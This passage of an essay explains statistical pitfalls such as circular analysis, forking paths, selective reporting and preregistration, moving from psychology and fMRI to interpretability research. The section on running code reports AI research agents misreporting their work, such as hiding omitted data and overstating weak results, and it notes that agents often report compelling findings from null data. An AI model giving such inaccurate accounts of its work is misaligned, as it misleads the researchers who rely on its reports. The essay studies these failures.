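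Researchers had failed to correct for multiple tests, and the reform was to make correction across the whole brain a standard requirement. Every major software package already offered such a correction, but Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers avoided it because they didn't want to lose statistical power.

### Circular analysis and its defenders

Double dipping, or circular analysis, was also common. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42 percent). Another 20 gave too little information to tell. They cautioned that many of the papers' main claims could still be right.

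One neuroimaging demonstration applies directly to probes. Researchers chose voxels using all the data from an experiment, then split the data to train and test a classifier. The classifier identified both the kind of object a person was looking at and the judgement the person was making about it with over 90 percent accuracy. The same procedure gave equally good results on random numbers. When the researchers chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the judgement and to about 75 percent for the object, which was still significant. A train-test split therefore gives no protection if the features have already been selected on the full dataset.

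Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from correlations that looked too good. Noise in two measurements lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

With reliabilities of about 0.8 for personality tests and 0.7 for fMRI, even a perfect relationship should give an average correlation of just under 0.75. Yet published correlations of 0.88 and 0.96 were easy to find. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had computed their correlations, and 53 replied. Of these, 28 had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

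Small samples make this especially misleading. With ten people, a correlation has to exceed 0.72 to reach a one-sided p-value of 0.01. Every voxel that passes has a correlation at least that high, even if the data are noise. With 18 people, the minimum is 0.54.

The paper drew strong objections. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.*, pointed out that a whole-brain search with a proper correction validly tests where a correlation exists, so the examples based on pure noise did not apply to studies that had made the correction. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, accepted that the correlations were biased but estimated the bias at a modest 0.12.

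In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion"* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that the corrected tests were valid but objected to the size of the reported effects, which researchers had interpreted as meaningful. In one article, they had claimed that brain activity explained 74 percent of the variation in a trait, compared with 16 percent for a questionnaire. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis with independent data. In it, a correlation of about 0.81 fell to 0.56, which reduced the variance explained from 66 to 31 percent. This case shows that a real effect can be badly exaggerated, but one case can't establish the typical bias.

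Circular selection can also create a false contrast between groups. In one study, activity in a brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen the region for its correlation in men, so only the men's figure was inflated. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by choosing a feature for its large effect in a reasoning model and then using the same data to report that the effect is much smaller in the base model.

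To fix this, both groups proposed selecting on one part of the data and measuring on another. Makin and Orban de Xivry later included circular analysis in their list of ten mistakes for authors and reviewers to look for.

### One reported test, many possible ones

Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) date the start of psychology's reforms to 2010–2012. One of the events that prompted them was an article by Daryl Bem, whose nine experiments seemed to show that people can sense the future. *False-positive psychology* (2011), by the same researchers, showed how easily standard methods can produce such results. It reported a real experiment in which people were nearly a year and a half younger after listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after listening to another song (p = 0.040). The result depended on flexible choices, including when to stop collecting data and whether to adjust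 for the participants' fathers' ages.

They also simulated experiments with no effect, starting with 20 people per condition, and counted how often a researcher with some freedom would find p < 0.05:

| Freedom | False positives |
|---|---|
| Two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more people per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
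| Three conditions, with the option to drop one | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The problem was undisclosed flexibility, and Simmons and colleagues proposed six requirements for authors to address it, such as deciding in advance when to stop collecting data and reporting every measure and condition. Disclosure became much more common, though researchers sometimes misunderstood the reasoning behind it. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 article that cited their work to justify a small sample, arguing that a larger one might produce a false positive. If there is no effect, a valid test at the 5 percent significance level has a 5 percent chance of a false positive at any sample size.

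The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in 2013 that the problem can arise even if a researcher runs only one test. They called it the garden of forking paths. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether replacing "Wait" matters. She plots her data and sees little change in the success rate but a clear change in response length, so she tests length and gets p = 0.03. If the plot had looked different, she would have tested the success rate.

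Let y be the data and φ(y) the analysis a researcher chooses after seeing them. Her result is T(y; φ(y)), but the usual p-value is calculated as if she would have chosen the same φ for any y. Suppose she has two independent outcomes and always tests the one with the larger standardised difference. At the 5 percent level, her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, the same as if she had run both tests and reported the better one. With three such two-way choices there are eight possible analyses, and the rate could reach 34 percent, though it would be lower if the analyses gave similar results. Correcting for the number of tests she ran would not reduce the rate, because she ran only one.

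A researcher may not even remember making an analytic choice. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they lose track of which came first. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) discusses a common example from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, where researchers adjust the analysis time window to the peaks they see in the data.

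### Replication rates and the role of selection

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Significant results were reported in 97 percent of the original studies but only 36 percent of the replications. The average effect in the replications was about half the original size.

Selection alone could cause a drop of that size. Suppose journals publish only estimates more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, and the true effect is 1.3 standard errors. The published estimates would average 2.6 standard errors, twice the true effect. Each study would have a 25 percent chance of a significant result, which is low but not unusual for small experiments. Differences in participants or procedures may also have contributed. One reform that spread in response was the Registered Report, in which a journal decides whether to accept a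 study before the results exist.

Yoav Benjamini, co-inventor of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, argued in *Selective Inference: The Silent Killer of Replicability* (2020) that unaddressed selection does more harm than p-values, which some journals had blamed. He added that replacing p-values with confidence intervals doesn't remove selection. Intervals can also fail after selection, as they did in the simulation where an ordinary 90 percent interval for the best of 100 candidates contained the true value less than 1 percent of the time.

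Benjamini's evidence came from the same 100 psychology studies. A typical article reported more than 70 results, and only about one in ten articles made even a partial correction for selecting among them. When Benjamini and colleagues applied a correction, about 20 of the main findings lost significance, and only one of these had replicated. This suggests that correction would have removed many false findings and few true ones. However, correction mostly removes findings with p-values close to 0.05, so a stricter threshold alone might have removed many of the same ones.

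### Seventy teams and one dataset

To measure analytic flexibility directly, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked each team to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams used the same sequence of analysis steps. For one hypothesis, 84 percent of teams reported a significant result, and for three others, at most 6 percent did. For the remaining five, between 21 and 37 percent did, so two teams picked at random would disagree on any one of these about 34 to 47 percent of the time.

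Many teams that disagreed had similar maps of brain activity before they applied a threshold. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the final choices in the analysis, such as where to set the threshold and how to define a brain region. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommended sharing the maps from before thresholding and reporting the results of several analyses. A token-importance study can follow the first recommendation by publishing every token's score, including those below the threshold.

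### The same test for circuits

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran a similar study for interpretability, using a grid of settings instead of human teams. It examined the circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible one.

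Mahale varied seven choices and took each option from published software. This gave 18,480 planned combinations, but one of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim, for example that the behaviour depends on early layers and many components.

Two combinations picked at random from the 7,561 led to different claims 73.2 percent of the time. Mahale calls this the flip rate. The most common claim, early layers and many components, had a share of 41.1 percent. The second, late layers and few components, had 28.5 percent. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of its connections. The table shows how often two analysts would still disagree if they agreed on one choice:

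| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| How the altered prompts differ from the originals | 70.9% |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 70.7% |
| Quantity used to score connections | 70.2% |
| What replaces a removed connection | 70.1% |
| Measure of how well the circuit performs | 59.4% |

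The 73.2 percent overstates the disagreement about where the behaviour is located, because the circuits range from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit with thousands of connections includes nearly every component, so its size largely determines its claim. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections must have led to the most common claim, since no other claim about many components occurred often enough. These circuits account for 87 percent of that claim's occurrences. The contradiction between early and late layers is therefore largely between very large circuits and smaller ones.

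A fairer comparison uses circuits of equal size and considers only which layers they point to. The flip rate is then 27.1 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits of the same sizes. The circuits contain information about the model, but two analysts would still disagree more than a quarter of the time. They also could not defend their circuits as different descriptions of one mechanism, because whether one circuit succeeded on a prompt was almost unrelated to whether another did (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

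This result comes from one task in one small model, and the grid weights every combination equally, although experts might consider some of them poor choices. Even so, the problem is similar in size to the one in brain imaging. When Mahale reduced the claim to a choice between two statements, the flip rate was 39.5 percent, within the range for the five disputed hypotheses in the 70-team study.

### Running the code

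Studies of analytic variation assume that researchers ran the analysis they reported. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) checked this for 30 interpretability projects by rerunning their code. AI agents had produced ten replications of published work and ten answers to open questions, and people had written the other ten projects. An evaluation agent based on Claude Code and a human expert independently went through a checklist for each project.

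More than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The most common consistency failure was a missing statistical significance test. One research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for the first 20 examples without mentioning that it had left out the rest. The correlation across the full dataset was 0.72. Another agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported a known circuit, even though the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance. In a third project, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. One of the human projects lacked the code for two of its published analyses.

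The headline percentages partly reflect strict scoring. The evaluation agent ran three times, and an item had to pass all three runs. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5 percent of the time, a flawless project with ten items would have a 79 percent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95³⁰). Many failures were also mundane, such as missing packages. But the human experts, who were also authors of the study, found 87 failures on their own, so the problems aren't all errors by the evaluation agent. The agent found 67 of those 87 and another 51 that the experts missed.

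### Agents that test hypotheses cheaply

Research agents make it much easier to explore many forking paths in an analysis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each component of a known circuit does. In each round, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses and ran experiments to test them. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component, or roughly 14 to 23 hypotheses, although some were refinements of earlier ones. The whole study used 6,382 calls to experimental tools. The simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues showed that agents asked for a compelling finding often report one even when the data contain no effects.

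Haklay and colleagues judged the agent by whether it reproduced the explanations in six published analyses, and it seemed to do fairly well. But they found several reasons to distrust this test. One was that Claude could list the components of the indirect-object circuit and their roles from memory, so its agreement with the published account was not independent evidence. The agent did use the experiments to some extent, since its accuracy fell substantially when more than 70 percent of the results it received were scrambled. Smaller shares had a limited effect, which could mean that the agent relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

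The published explanations were sometimes doubtful too. One attention head had the label "previous-token head", but in 150 new texts it attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time. An agent that described this head correctly could have lost points.

Results also varied between runs. Haklay and colleagues scored each run on how coherently it grouped components that can stand in for one another. For a circuit that completes acronyms, the agent's average score was −0.02 and its best was 0.30, while the human experts' grouping scored 0.16. The researchers report both the agent's average and its best score. Reporting only the best would have suggested that the agent outperforms the experts, even though its average score was lower than theirs.

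### Where the analogy with psychology breaks down

Replication is much easier in interpretability than in psychology. A psychologist who repeats a study needs new participants, and a failed replication may only mean that they differ from the original ones. An interpretability researcher can run the same model again, change one word and keep everything else fixed. If the effect of "Wait" disappears in new continuations from the same position, a change of population can't be the reason. For effects measured by sampling, generating a new batch of continuations is therefore often a better response to selection than applying a mathematical correction.

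These experiments also take little compute, so it is easy to keep trying. If a researcher tests replacements that have no effect, she needs 20 experiments on average to get p < 0.05. Requiring a replication that is significant in the same direction makes a false result much harder to get, provided that each finding gets only one replication. A false finding passes this second test 2.5 percent of the time, so on average she needs 40 false findings, each from about 20 experiments, and 40 replications, for a total of 840 experiments. If she can repeat the replication until it works, she needs only about 60, with 20 for the finding and 40 for the replication. At 200 continuations per experiment, the total falls from 168,000 continuations to 12,000. A reader can't tell the two procedures apart unless the researcher reports the failed attempts.

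AI agents could make it easier to check how many analyses a researcher tried, because software can record every call an agent makes. Psychologists mostly have to rely on each other's memory for this count. A complete log would show the number of attempts, as long as the researcher doesn't start a new log after each disappointing run.

Repeating an experiment with the same settings also doesn't reveal how much the result depends on them. In Mahale's study, two analysts with identical prompts disagreed almost as often as two analysts with different prompts. If each had repeated the analysis on new prompts with their own original settings, both could have replicated their own claims and still disagreed. In this respect, interpretability resembles the study with 70 teams more than the Open Science Collaboration's replications, which mostly kept the original analysis and changed the participants.

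### What preregistration can and can't do

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the results. It fixes φ, so a single planned test keeps its 5 percent error rate. In *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, researchers searched half of their brain scans and found that people with certain social views had less volume in one region. They registered this as a prediction before analysing the other half, which didn't confirm it.

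There is some evidence that preregistration changes the results reported across whole fields. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large, publicly funded American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration had become standard, only 2 of 25 did. In psychology, Scheel and colleagues (2021) found support for the first hypothesis in 44 percent of Registered Reports, compared with 96 percent of ordinary articles. Both comparisons are observational, so other factors may have contributed. Treatments may have become harder to improve, and psychologists may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas. But the differences are so large that less selective reporting probably explains a good part of them.

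A preregistered plan only helps if researchers follow it. Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared early preregistered articles in the journal *Psychological Science* with their plans. Of the 27 studies, 25 deviated from their plans, and only one of those disclosed every deviation.

Preregistration is also less convincing for quick model experiments. When a study takes less than a week, someone could run it first and register it afterwards, and the timestamp would look the same. Mahale fixed the decision rules on 6 August 2026 and dated the finished paper 12 August, and disclosed a small trial run made before the registration. A researcher could make her plan more credible by leaving part of the data to be settled after registration, for example by using a public lottery draw to choose the prompts.

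A preregistered result can also be misleading. Mahale planned to test whether claims differ more than the circuits' behaviour does. The planned comparison clearly supported this, but when Mahale held circuit size constant, the difference fell short of the preregistered threshold at six of ten sizes. Mahale reports both analyses, and the public plan shows that the second came later. Readers still have to judge which comparison is better, and in this case the later one is.

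### What multiverse reporting adds

A multiverse analysis reports the results of all defensible analyses instead of one. It suits interpretability because the extra analyses mostly take computing time. If replacing high-entropy tokens lowers accuracy under every reasonable threshold and kind of replacement, a reader needn't worry that the researcher picked a lucky combination. It is less clear whether multiverse analysis has made published findings in other fields more reliable.

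Mahale proposes that regulators have the company list the defensible analyses and accept a claim only if a large enough share of them, such as 80 percent, agree. But that share depends on which analyses are listed. In Mahale's grid, adding about 14,700 combinations that produce very large circuits would raise the leading claim's share from 41 to 80 percent without any new evidence. Someone other than the company should therefore draw up the list. The rule also has to specify how to treat analyses that fail, because more than half of Mahale's combinations produced no circuit and don't count towards the share.

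Agreement among analyses doesn't prove a claim either, because the analyses may share a flaw. In the earlier example, question difficulty caused both high-entropy tokens and wrong answers, so an analysis using any entropy threshold would have linked the two.

Disagreement can be equally hard to interpret. In Mahale's study, the choice that mattered most was how to measure a circuit's performance. The measures included sufficiency, which is how well the circuit works by itself, and comprehensiveness, which is how much performance the model loses without it. If a model has two redundant mechanisms, a circuit can be sufficient even though removing it barely affects the model's performance. Two analysts who use different measures may therefore reach different conclusions without either being wrong, because they have different target quantities. Running a separate multiverse for each target quantity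 is more informative, because any remaining disagreement then comes from the analysis rather than the question.
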